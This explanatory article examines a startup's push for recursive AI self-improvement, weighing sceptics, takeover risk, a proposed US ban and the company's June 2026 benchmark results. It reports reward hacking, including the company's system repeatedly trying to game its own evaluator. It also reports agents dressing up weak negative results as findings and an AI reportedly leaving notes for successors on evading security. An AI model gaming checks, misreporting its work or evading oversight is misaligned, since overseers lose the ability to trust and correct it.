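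The practice is widespread and seems to work. The programmer Willison observed in September that 2026 was the year coding agents took off among OpenAI's researchers, as they did almost everywhere else. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI caused most of the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's researchers mainly used the models as assistants. Outsiders can't properly check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

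None of this counts against self-improvement. If ordinary use of AI assistants has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, a fully automatic loop looks more plausible. But the same evidence is bad news for a small company whose selling point is the loop, because much richer rivals already have a working version in which people still do part of the work.

### Rocktäschel's reply

Rocktäschel answered Neubig by pointing to the spectrum drawn up by Weston and Foerster. Two companies can both use AI to improve AI and still differ in how much of itself the system is free to change. The table shows which of the five parts, from parameters to overall code, each kind of self-improvement can change:

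| Kind of self-improvement | What the system changes | Example | Main unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic training | Parameters | Pre-training a language model | Needs a lot of data and compute |
| Self-training | Parameters, data | Learning from its own solutions to problems | Reward hacking |
| Self-challenging | Parameters, data | Inventing its own practice tasks | Keeping the tasks correct and varied |
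| Self-evaluation | Parameters, data, objective | Learning from grades it gives itself | Knowing whether the grades are reliable |
| Self-modification | Parameters, objective, architecture, code | Searching for better network designs | Making sure the changes are safe and correct |
| Recursive self-improvement | All five | Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, in theory | Building one at all, and safely |

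The reply is fair as far as it goes. An engineer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the training software is a long way from a system that redesigns its own architecture and objective. But the large laboratories aren't stuck at the top of the table. Weston and Foerster describe synthetic data and models that act as judges as standard building blocks of frontier models. They also list AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, under self-modification. (They themselves would rather keep people in the loop than reach the last row.)

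The spectrum also leaves out who approves the changes. If Anthropic's engineers had Claude rewrite all five parts of its successor and approved each change themselves, the company could meet every criterion on the spectrum while doing exactly what Neubig describes. Chen and colleagues also sort systems by who validates an improvement. A person may review every change, an automatic test may judge the changes while people audit the outcomes, or the system may validate and apply its changes without any human review. Socher's own test, which demands full automation, concerns this kind of validation. A better answer to Neubig would therefore be that Recursive intends to let the system change more of itself and to have people decide less. That would be a real difference in workflow, though OpenAI and Anthropic are moving in the same direction.

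A controlled comparison could settle the matter. Two teams would start with the same base models and the same compute, with one directing its coding agents in the usual way and the other using Recursive's system. If the second team's models repeatedly improved by clearly more, Neubig would be wrong. The closest existing evidence is the Darwin Gödel Machine, where self-modification added to the gain. But every version in that experiment was automatic, so it doesn't show how the method compares with a good engineer using the same agent.

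### Yang's two gaps

Zitong Yang's doubts apply to the large laboratories as much as to Recursive. He told Schlak that a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break that into smaller tasks by itself. Today's models can't do this, so people still choose what to improve. AI also isn't good enough at judging its own results. Developers still have to check AI-written code line by line because too often it doesn't work. A system that can't tell good results from bad ones may stall after the first loop.

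Solving the second of these problems would not solve the first. Accurate timing can show that a change made training faster, but not that speed was the right thing to work on. Chen and colleagues likewise separate verification from the prior problem of choosing what is worth evaluating.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities together. The study used the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for running experiments, and full web access. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results.

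The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the human authors. They then dismissed their own hypotheses using small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented these weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A second system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in the company's own coding tool, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions.

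Feedback from AI reviewers complicates Yang's account. The agents had to submit their drafts to these reviewers, which never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds and found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. So AI could detect that the work was poor. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing work when they should have started again. In this case the loop stalled between Yang's two gaps, because the system had a usable verdict but failed to act on it properly.

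Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew an AI had written the submissions, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. The experiment is still the most direct test of the kind of research Recursive wants to automate.

Agents do much better when people supply the question and a program can score the answer. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes an Anthropic experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers made modest progress in about a week. Agents working for a combined 800 hours came close to solving the problem, but people had chosen it for them.

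The founders would close the first gap with open-endedness, since a search that generates its own tasks would not need people to choose them. They would presumably close the second with the self-written benchmarks that GV expects. But GV's expectation does not show that anyone has such a solution, and Schlak found the founders guarded about exactly how they are proceeding. Clune says that solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining, which is hard to reconcile with the NeurIPS experiment, where the agents struggled to know when to abandon a plan.

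A system would refute Yang's argument if it received a budget and a general goal, chose a problem its makers had not named, and accepted or rejected its own results in agreement with later independent tests. Yang doesn't rule out such a system. Schlak describes him as uncertain whether models will ever improve themselves autonomously, but in the slides for his dissertation defence in March, Yang (2026) asked whether AI can become really stronger than its creator and answered "Absolutely yes!"

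His argument there was an analogy. Einstein's equations of gravity implied that the universe could not be static. Einstein didn't believe it and altered them in 1917, but observations in 1929 supported the original version. Yang concludes that the theory surpassed its creator from the start. The example does show that a theory can be more accurate than its creator's judgement, but physicists had to work out what the equations implied, and the equations did not improve themselves.

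Yang's objection applies to every laboratory, not just Recursive, because none has closed these gaps. The first company to do so would have a very large advantage, so Recursive could reasonably say that closing them is its business plan.

### Small gains and creative leaps

Prominent researchers, including the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, have tried for years to get AI models to train and improve other AI systems. John Thickstun, a sceptic, said these efforts had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps, the Los Angeles Times reported in September.

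Yang's own experiments show what such improvements look like. One model proposed ideas in words, another component turned them into code and ran them, and the results went into a bank of past ideas that the system could combine or depart from. The two tasks were to raise a model's score on a mathematics test through further training, and to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard:

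| Task | Starting point | AI search | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time | 36.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

On the first task, the AI search slightly beat the best human result, which came from a Stanford course assignment. On the second, it nearly halved the training time, but people competing on a public leaderboard had trained the model more than nine times faster than the AI search had. Yang concluded that human researchers were stronger and that AI made up for it by doing more work. In his dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) likewise claims only that AI can search a larger space of training methods than people can explore by hand.

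That was in March. By August, Kirgis and colleagues could cite agents that outperformed human experts at optimising language models of about that size. In November, researchers went further and had models directly edit the numbers inside a network, without any training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes two such experiments. In one, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016 per cent of a small model's parameters, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. In the other, a 27-billion-parameter model edited itself, and its best attempt raised its accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent.

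The first gain is sizeable, but such a tiny edit probably brought out an ability the small model already had, and by Socher's standard one AI improving another doesn't count as recursive. The second experiment was real self-modification, but every session started from the original model, so no gain built on an earlier one. In both cases, people came up with the creative part, which was the idea of editing the parameters directly.

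AI has plainly made leaps in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems, which The Algorithmic Bridge mentions, are among the most famous in the subject. In September, OpenAI's agents solved one of them by showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even so, the result is clearly more than a small gain. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) reports seeing AI produce a new research idea in mechanism design, a branch of economic theory.

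So AI can make at least some creative leaps. Thickstun's claim is only about AI improving AI, and it still fits the public record. Mathematical problems are stated precisely, and a computer can check a finished proof. Nobody can state the problem of finding a better way to build AI so exactly, and testing a promising idea may require an expensive training run. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, and a laboratory that had made a leap might well not disclose it.

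The clearest counterexample would be an idea from an AI system that mattered as much as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and that rival laboratories adopted because it worked. The lack of such an idea so far doesn't make the goal impossible, and Thickstun doesn't say it does. Self-improvement might not need leaps if small gains keep accumulating, although the futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, is sceptical of a rapid take-off. The lack of large advances matters more for Recursive's business prospects. Other companies can find small gains by running more experiments, so a company with little compute needs some large ones.

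### What counts as the "self"

Eryk Salvaggio, a writer and artist, asks what exactly is improving itself. In practice, people choose the goals, other people's writing supplies the data, and a factory makes the chips. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that where we draw a system's boundaries affects what we think it can do.

The definition matters because whether an AI is improving itself depends on what "itself" includes. If it includes a whole company, with its staff and data centres, then Anthropic is already improving itself, and the computer industry has done so ever since engineers first used computers to design chips. Counting only one model's parameters, the 27-billion-parameter model improved itself for a single round. Conitzer found the same confusion at an AI safety event in October, where a working group had to ask whether the term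 still applies if people supply the hardware or approve each step. He adds that approval may mean little once people no longer understand what they are approving.

Socher's definition of self-improvement covers everything from the first stage of training to the harness, but not chips or power stations. Schmidhuber has a wider definition that includes hardware. He told Schlak that the true leap will come when robots can operate the machines that build more robots, and he regards self-improving hardware as the ultimate form of scaling. Socher's definition is precise enough to test, but a system could meet it and still depend on people for every chip it runs on.

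Salvaggio's second argument is that a fully enclosed loop will degrade. He compares it to a microphone near its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it becomes a howl. A swarm of agents usually consists of many copies of one model, so the agents tend to converge on the same ideas, but improvement needs more varied input. He also thinks the recent gains in code and mathematics came largely from training on problems with checkable answers, and that they don't imply progress in the other skills self-improvement needs.

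The microphone comparison doesn't always hold. AlphaZero became superhuman by playing only against itself, because the rules of the game gave it a reliable outside standard. Salvaggio's main evidence, the NeurIPS experiment, supports his claim that agents get stuck but not his explanation, because those agents weren't cut off from outside input. They had the web and outside reviewers but used neither well.

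His worry about sameness is harder to dismiss, but the founders have a better answer to it than most of their competitors. An archive that keeps unpromising designs helps preserve variety, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did much worse without one. Socher's plan to draw on measurements and physical laboratories would also bring in information from outside the loop. However, if one base model writes every entry in the archive, the entries may differ less than they appear to.

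To test Salvaggio's view, researchers would have to decide in advance what people may supply. They could provide only chips and electricity while a system changed its own parameters, code and training data for many generations, and measure it on tests withheld from it. Steady improvement without convergence would prove him wrong. He calls meeting the need for diverse input "not an impossible task", so he objects to the sealed loop, not the goal. If he is right about variety, open-ended search is a sensible speciality for a company.

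Some believers in rapid progress accept part of the sceptics' case. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. Yang's dissertation describes a similar weakness. After pre-training, a model needs a great deal of data to absorb new knowledge from a small, specialised set of documents. An automated researcher with that weakness could run thousands of experiments and learn much less from them than a person would.

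## The case against building it, and Jeff Clune's reply

Some critics, including Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, oppose Recursive's plan because they think it might work, whereas the sceptics expect the loop to stall. Aguirre told the Associated Press that AI companies are now much closer to the big leaps that earlier experiments failed to produce, as reported in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Much of his worry is about speed. AI works much faster than people, so the research accelerates as AI takes over more of it.

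### How people could lose control

A self-improvement loop with no people in it can run faster than people can inspect it. Suppose each new version takes a day to build and a week to examine. By the time reviewers finish examining the first version, the eighth is running. They could slow the loop to their own pace, but would lose most of the speed that made it attractive.

Each version also builds the next, so a flaw in its aims can pass to later versions. Suppose each new version has a 99 per cent chance (an invented figure) of keeping the aims people intended. The chance that 50 versions in a row keep them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. For 100 versions it is about 37 per cent. An AI may already have tried, on a small scale, to influence its successors. Schlak describes a Reuters report, based on several unnamed sources, that an AI at OpenAI had left notes on how future versions could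 get around the company's security measures.

People might then be unable to correct the system. Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve less of it if someone switches the system off or changes the goal, so a capable enough system has a reason to prevent both.

None of this is certain. A later version might fix an earlier fault. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's keeps old versions, so people could return to one from before the fault if they noticed it and still controlled the computers. If the loop stalls after a few rounds, there will be little to control. The danger is greatest in a loop that is long, fast and fully automatic, and full automation is part of Socher's definition of recursive self-improvement.

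The large laboratories are moving in the same direction. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI to soon do most of the work of developing better AI. People would eventually just read experimental results and review reports.

It is also unclear what people should prepare for. Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, describes three possible outcomes if AI's self-improvement accelerates. AI might become much stronger than it is today but still act mainly through computers. It might run factories and robots but reason in ways people can follow. Or it might understand the world in terms people can't grasp, so that asking for their views would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Better cybersecurity would help with the mildest outcome but do little about the last. Conitzer doesn't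 know how anyone would show which to expect.

### The warnings of November 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made ChatGPT possible, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November he gave three public lectures in Toronto, speaking only for himself. He said that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). By a takeover he means AI systems pursuing their own aims and deciding what happens in the world, with people as unable to stop them as one person would be to stop the United States Army.

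Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the way companies currently train AI produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Self-improvement would make such models far more capable before anyone had a dependable remedy.

Stopping halfway would be hard too. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that the laboratories' security is so weak that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there would be a good chance of someone stealing or leaking it.

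Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at about 50 per cent if the industry builds AI as fast as it possibly can. He thinks the real risk is much lower because he doesn't expect the industry to go that fast. In September he had estimated a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The September figures don't assume maximum speed, so they can't be compared directly with the 50 per cent estimate. He calls all these numbers subjective opinions and has no mathematical model behind them.

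He has better evidence about the speed of progress. On a benchmark of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours, AI now does about 40 per cent acceptably, up from less than 2 per cent a year earlier. In two months he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from a half to about two thirds. But rapid progress doesn't show that capable systems would try to seize control. That part of the warning is based on his account of what training does to models.

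Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Infobae cites a suspicion from the technology site Gizmodo that urgency helps safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that motive. Christiano does run a safety non-profit, but he also helps to oversee OpenAI, which has a lot to lose if people believe him.

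### Criticism of Recursive by name

Few critics have singled out Recursive. Most criticize the larger companies, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

The main exception is Conitzer, who objects to the word "safe" in Recursive's description of itself on its website as "pioneering safe, self-improving superintelligence". He argues that nobody can call recursive self-improvement safe, because nobody understands its risks yet. He doesn't examine Recursive's methods, and his point would apply to any other company that made the same claim.

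Socher answered such fears in October, when Recursive released Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. Flint is the closest the company has come to releasing a product. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, "our small team of people and agents" built it in under four months, and the company's automated research system, now called the Eureka Machine, helped with nearly every part. Constantin (2026) noted in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* that some researchers fear self-improving AI could escape human control. Socher said this was closer to science fiction than to a real risk, according to Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA* (2026). He wants the Eureka Machine to reach full recursive self-improvement, but always supervised by people who can interrupt it.

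That answer is much more dismissive than his co-founder Clune's. Clune has been writing about the risks of this kind of AI since before ChatGPT existed.

### Creativity and control

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, written at Uber's AI laboratory, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether people can keep an open-ended search safe without losing the creativity that makes it useful. They say that someone who runs such a search is more like the regulator of an economy, who sets the incentives and then waits to see what people do, than a product designer.

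They distinguish three kinds of aim and use biological evolution as a test case, treating it as if someone had started it to produce beneficial intelligence:

| Kind of aim | Meaning | In evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the designer really wants, including safety | Beneficial general intelligence |
| Explicit incentive | What the search rewards | Surviving and reproducing |
| Agent incentive | What the resulting agents want | Food, sex and other human desires |

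Reward hacking can occur in any AI system whose explicit incentive differs from the ideal objective. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt for ever. The problem is worse in an open-ended search, where the incentive is only a guess about what will lead to something good.

The agents can also pursue goals other than the ones the search rewarded. Hunger helped our ancestors survive, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does. Ecoffet and his colleagues see a good side to this, because people also learned to question their desires and to value justice, love and art. A species devoted purely to reproduction would have dropped much of that as inefficient. An agent that develops its own goals might therefore turn out better than one that pursues only what it was rewarded for.

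This example is unsettling for anyone who hopes to control a superintelligence, because humanity stands for the AI and evolution stands for the designer that lost control of it.

Human attempts to steer living things have had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for. An open-ended search might also invent new kinds of neural network, which people would have to learn to understand. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest experiments, such as copying a search partway through and seeing how far the copies diverge, but say they have few confident recommendations.

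Five years later, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) still described the problem as unsolved. It added that constraints that work early on may stop working as the system changes, so people would have to keep revising them.

### Clune's reply: the benefits

In his May 2026 essay, Clune tells people who worry about self-improving AI, "I am one of you." He says he has lost sleep over the question for more than a decade. He gives three reasons for working on it anyway: the benefits outweigh the risks, someone will build it in any case, and the same methods can make AI safer.

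Clune thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance, give everyone a nearly free personal education and spare the environment. He expects massive disruption on the way and thinks society will have to rethink how it shares resources. He concludes that the good is likely to outweigh the bad, but gives no probabilities.

It is hard to judge the claim without them. Let B be the value of success, C the harm of a catastrophe and p the chance of the catastrophe. If those are the only two outcomes, going ahead is worthwhile when

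(1 − p) × B > p × C, which means p < B / (B + C)

If the catastrophe would be as bad as success would be good, p has to be below 50 per cent, and if it would be nine times as bad, below 10 per cent. Christiano's September estimate of 15 per cent within three years falls between those limits. So two people could agree about every benefit on Clune's list and still reach opposite conclusions.

The sum also compares building self-improving AI with never having it. A more realistic alternative is to build it later, or with more human involvement. Some of the children with leukaemia whom Clune writes about would die waiting for a cure if it were delayed. But a few years' delay could easily be justified if it greatly reduced the chance of a catastrophe. In his essay, Clune doesn't compare building it now with building it later, which is the comparison that matters most for deciding whether to start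 now.

### Clune's reply: inevitability

Clune also believes that humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should help. He gave Schlak even odds that it would arrive within five years, which is consistent with its being inevitable eventually. But people can still affect when it arrives and who builds it. So its inevitability is a reason to join only if joining doesn't hasten its arrival, or if it puts more careful people in the lead.

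Conitzer's game theory helps here. In his model, two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Whoever starts it gains 1, and each project does an expected damage of r to both parties. With r set at 1.5, one party's results are:

| Your choice | Rival builds, and your project adds no risk | Rival builds, and your project adds equal risk | Rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|---|
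| Build | −0.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Don't build | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

If the rival is going ahead and one more project adds no risk, it makes sense to join. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is already lighting candles, the other might as well enjoy some too. But both would be better off if neither did, and each lights candles only because the other does. When companies all say the others will build it anyway, they can help make that prediction true.

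If each project adds its own risk, joining is a mistake even when the rival goes ahead. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between.

The model leaves out Clune's main hope, which is that his involvement will lower the risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent if another company gets there first and 10 per cent if Recursive does, and that Recursive has a 5 per cent chance of being first. Joining the race then lowers the overall risk from 20 to 19.5 per cent. But if the extra competition makes the other companies hurry and raises their risk to 21 per cent, the overall risk becomes 20.45 per cent, slightly higher than if Recursive had stayed out. Clune doesn't estimate either effect. Recursive has so much less money than its rivals that any benefit from its being first must be multiplied by a small probability.

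It is also unclear whether self-improving AI is inevitable. Thirty years after Dolly the sheep was born, nobody is known to have cloned a human, and many countries forbid it. AI is harder to stop because it promises far more money and military power than cloning did. But governments have hardly tried to stop self-improving AI, so it is too early to say that they can't.

### Clune's reply: safer AI

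Whether open-ended methods make AI safer is an empirical question. Clune points to three projects by him and his colleagues, including Rainbow Teaming, that automatically search advanced models for surprising abilities and failures. He expects developers to use the results to fix the weaknesses, also automatically.

Such searches could plausibly find faults that people would miss. But the claim supports Recursive's plan only if the searches can keep up with a system that is changing itself, and if the patches remove faults rather than just hide them. Christiano's point about models that learn to cheat more cleverly is a reason for doubt. Clune's essay names the methods but gives no measurements.

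Conitzer has a more basic objection to leaving safety research entirely to AI. If people build a system that does all the work of giving AI good aims, building it will be the last such work they do. They would have to get it right, and he doubts that they can while they know so little about what they are guarding against. He still thinks getting some help from AI is a good idea.

Clune's reasoning also has a gap. Rainbow Teaming works on models that companies have trained in the ordinary way. Its success is a good reason to fund open-ended safety research, but that research doesn't need a system that rewrites itself.

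### Two middle positions

Weston and Foerster, who were both at Meta when they wrote their paper in December 2025, want people and AI to improve each other, which they call "co-improvement". Companies would train AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing a problem and designing the experiment to working out what went wrong. Foerster had earlier worked with Clune on The AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research from start to finish. He and Weston distinguish co-improvement from that approach, and aim for better research rather than more papers.

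They argue that co-improvement would be faster than self-improvement because people and AI are currently good at different things, and AI isn't yet mature enough to improve itself fully. They say it would also be safer because people could steer at every step. A system told to "solve AI" on its own might pursue a version of that goal that ignores human needs.

METR's findings at Anthropic, where researchers mainly used AI as an assistant, fit the claim about speed. But Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. As it does, people will become the slowest part of the process, and companies will be tempted to remove them. Weston and Foerster also concede that success would produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. Co-improvement would give people more chances to guide the AI's development before then, but they could still lose control of it afterwards.

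Dean Ball accepts AI helping to build its successors, but not directing the work. Ball works at OpenAI but was giving only his own views when he wrote about this in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in November. He calls it *weak recursion* when a technology is a key input into making better versions of itself. For example, iron tools helped smiths make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. *Strong recursion* is when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself. He says this has never happened, as far as anyone knows.

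Ball thinks letting AI control its successors with little or no practical human oversight is a bad idea, and he supports outlawing it worldwide. He expects that weak recursion could make AI considerably more dangerous within about a year, but he opposes banning it. AI companies use AI to monitor their agents and study how models work, so he thinks a ban would make safety harder to achieve. He would instead require audits, public reports of incidents, and outside evaluators working within the largest companies. His distinction between the two kinds of recursion suits his employer, OpenAI, which depends on weak recursion, but it may still be a sensible one.

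This distinction is hard to apply. Flint, which people and agents built together, would be allowed, but the fully automatic loop that Socher is aiming for sounds like strong recursion. His promise that people will be able to interrupt the process may not be enough, because Ball wants them to be in control in practice as well as in name. Conitzer also worries that people will approve what they no longer understand, and gives the example of a judge deciding on bail after an AI has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system on a familiar question, researchers will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman system on the design of its successor.

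### The demand for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is broader than the usual definition because it includes AI that only matches people. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

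Some employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

The bill does this indirectly. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the phrase appears once, without a definition. The bill instead lists six "precursor" traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any of them. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Recursive is trying to build a system that can do this, so the bill would outlaw its main project and probably also its investors' funding.

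The bill would also reach much further. Reason, a libertarian magazine generally hostile to regulation, notes that the bill's sponsors say today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". On that reading, the bill already covers the leading companies' current models, including the weak recursion that Ball wants to keep legal.

Casar has since proposed a narrower ban. On 6 November, the day after METR published its findings on Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI". In a podcast released five days later, he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the new Congress and thought some Republicans might support it. When the host asked how the ban would work, he referred to the broader Act. A narrow bill would need its own definition. If it used the Act's wording, it would forbid much of what Anthropic and OpenAI do every day. A ban on what Ball calls strong recursion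 would forbid something nobody has yet done, though it could well cover Socher's stated goal.

An American ban alone might move the work abroad, and Recursive already has an office in London. Casar wants to combine a pause with an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China", according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. He argues that pausing the most advanced American work would slow China down too, because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. If he could get such a treaty and it held, Clune's claim of inevitability would look much weaker.

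Neither proposal was law in early December 2026. Unless the Act passes before the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Their prospects have improved because Democrats won both houses in November, as the law firm WilmerHale describes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). But President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". If he vetoed a ban, overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in each house.

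## What the company's system achieved in June 2026

The first "precursor" trait in Sanders and Casar's bill is the ability to automate AI research. Recursive published its first evidence of that ability on 11 June 2026, a month after its launch, when it released early results from an automated research system on three public benchmarks. One tests how good a small model can get in a fixed amount of training, another how fast a small model can be trained, and the third how efficiently programs use the chips. Socher's company reported a new best result on all three:

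| Benchmark | Measure | Earlier best | Recursive | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Bits per byte after five minutes of training (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 | 2.8% lower |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Seconds needed to train a model to a set standard | 79.7 | 77.5 | 2.8% less time |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average score on 235 chip programs (1.0 is the estimated limit) | 0.699 | 0.754 | 18% of the remaining gap |

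The 18 per cent gain looks much larger than the other two mainly because it is a percentage of the improvement that was still possible, while the others are percentages of the whole.

### How the system works

The system starts from a target, such as a shorter training time. It then repeatedly proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses what it has learned to choose the next experiment. According to Loop Daily (2026), Socher calls the system "v0.1" of his Eureka machine.

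The first benchmark is based on autoresearch, a very simple loop of this kind that Andrej Karpathy had already published. Autoresearch has three main files, according to *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* by bhavsarpratik. The first holds the fixed parts, such as data preparation. The second trains the model, and the agent rewrites it. The third contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes. The agent changes one thing, trains for a fixed time, compares the score with the best so far, and keeps or undoes the change. Because every run takes the same time, the scores are directly comparable.

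Karpathy's loop always builds on its best version so far. Recursive's system runs many lines of research at once, stores useful findings from earlier experiments and combines promising branches. Suppose one branch finds a better way to adjust the model's parameters and another finds a form of attention (the mechanism that lets a model relate each word to earlier ones) that needs less computation. The two changes might work even better together or might interfere with each other, so the system has to test the combination in a new experiment.

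The system also checks for lucky results. Training begins from random numbers, so the same program scores slightly differently each time it runs. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeping the highest scorer favours lucky programs. The system therefore reruns the winner from other random starting points, called seeds, to measure how much of the gain is real. It also needed to check for reward hacking, because it repeatedly tried to game its own evaluator.

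Recursive says the design uses principles of open-ended algorithms, but the tasks were not open-ended. People chose each one, and each had a single number to improve. The company picked them partly because they give quick feedback, have clear measures and vary little between runs. That makes sense for a first test, but it leaves the first of Yang's two gaps open.

Quick feedback also lets a company make up for a lack of insight by running more experiments. At five minutes a run, one chip can complete 288 experiments a day, and 100 chips can complete 28,800. Socher said in his July talk that the system needed "a little more than a day or two" for the first benchmark. We can't tell whether that was a small search or a huge one without knowing how many chips the system used.

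### A better model in five minutes

In NanoChat Autoresearch, the task is to train a small language model on a single graphics chip for five minutes and make it as good as possible at predicting text. The measure is *bits per byte*. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an ordinary English letter takes up one byte. To get the score, the benchmark looks at the probability p that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next in a text of N bytes:

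bits per byte = −(1/N) × (log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + log₂ p₃ + …)

A token adds 1 bit to the total if the model gave it a one in two chance, 2 bits if the chance was one in four, and nothing if the model predicted it with certainty. Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens of different lengths.

The score also measures how far the model could compress the text. A million bytes would shrink to about 117,200 bytes at 0.9372 bits per byte and to about 113,900 at 0.9109, so Recursive's model would save about 3,300 more bytes.

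The last improvements to a language model are expensive, so a 2.8 per cent improvement matters more than its size suggests. Recursive's program also matched the quality of Karpathy's original overnight result in less training time than the best public program, which took roughly 1.3 times as long. If the public program needed four minutes, Recursive's would need about three minutes and five seconds. A developer who pays for training would care more about this time saving than about the 2.8 per cent.

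The earlier best came from autoresearch@home, a project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents had worked together on the same problem. It was much harder to beat than the result of Karpathy's single overnight run. Recursive was also fairly careful in its comparison, removing minor reward hacks from the project's best program and averaging that program's score over 10 seeds. Recursive's own system had searched on an older Nvidia chip, the H100, so the company moved the finished program to the newer B200, the chip used for the public results. The improvement held on the B200, which suggests that the system hadn't simply tuned the program to one chip.

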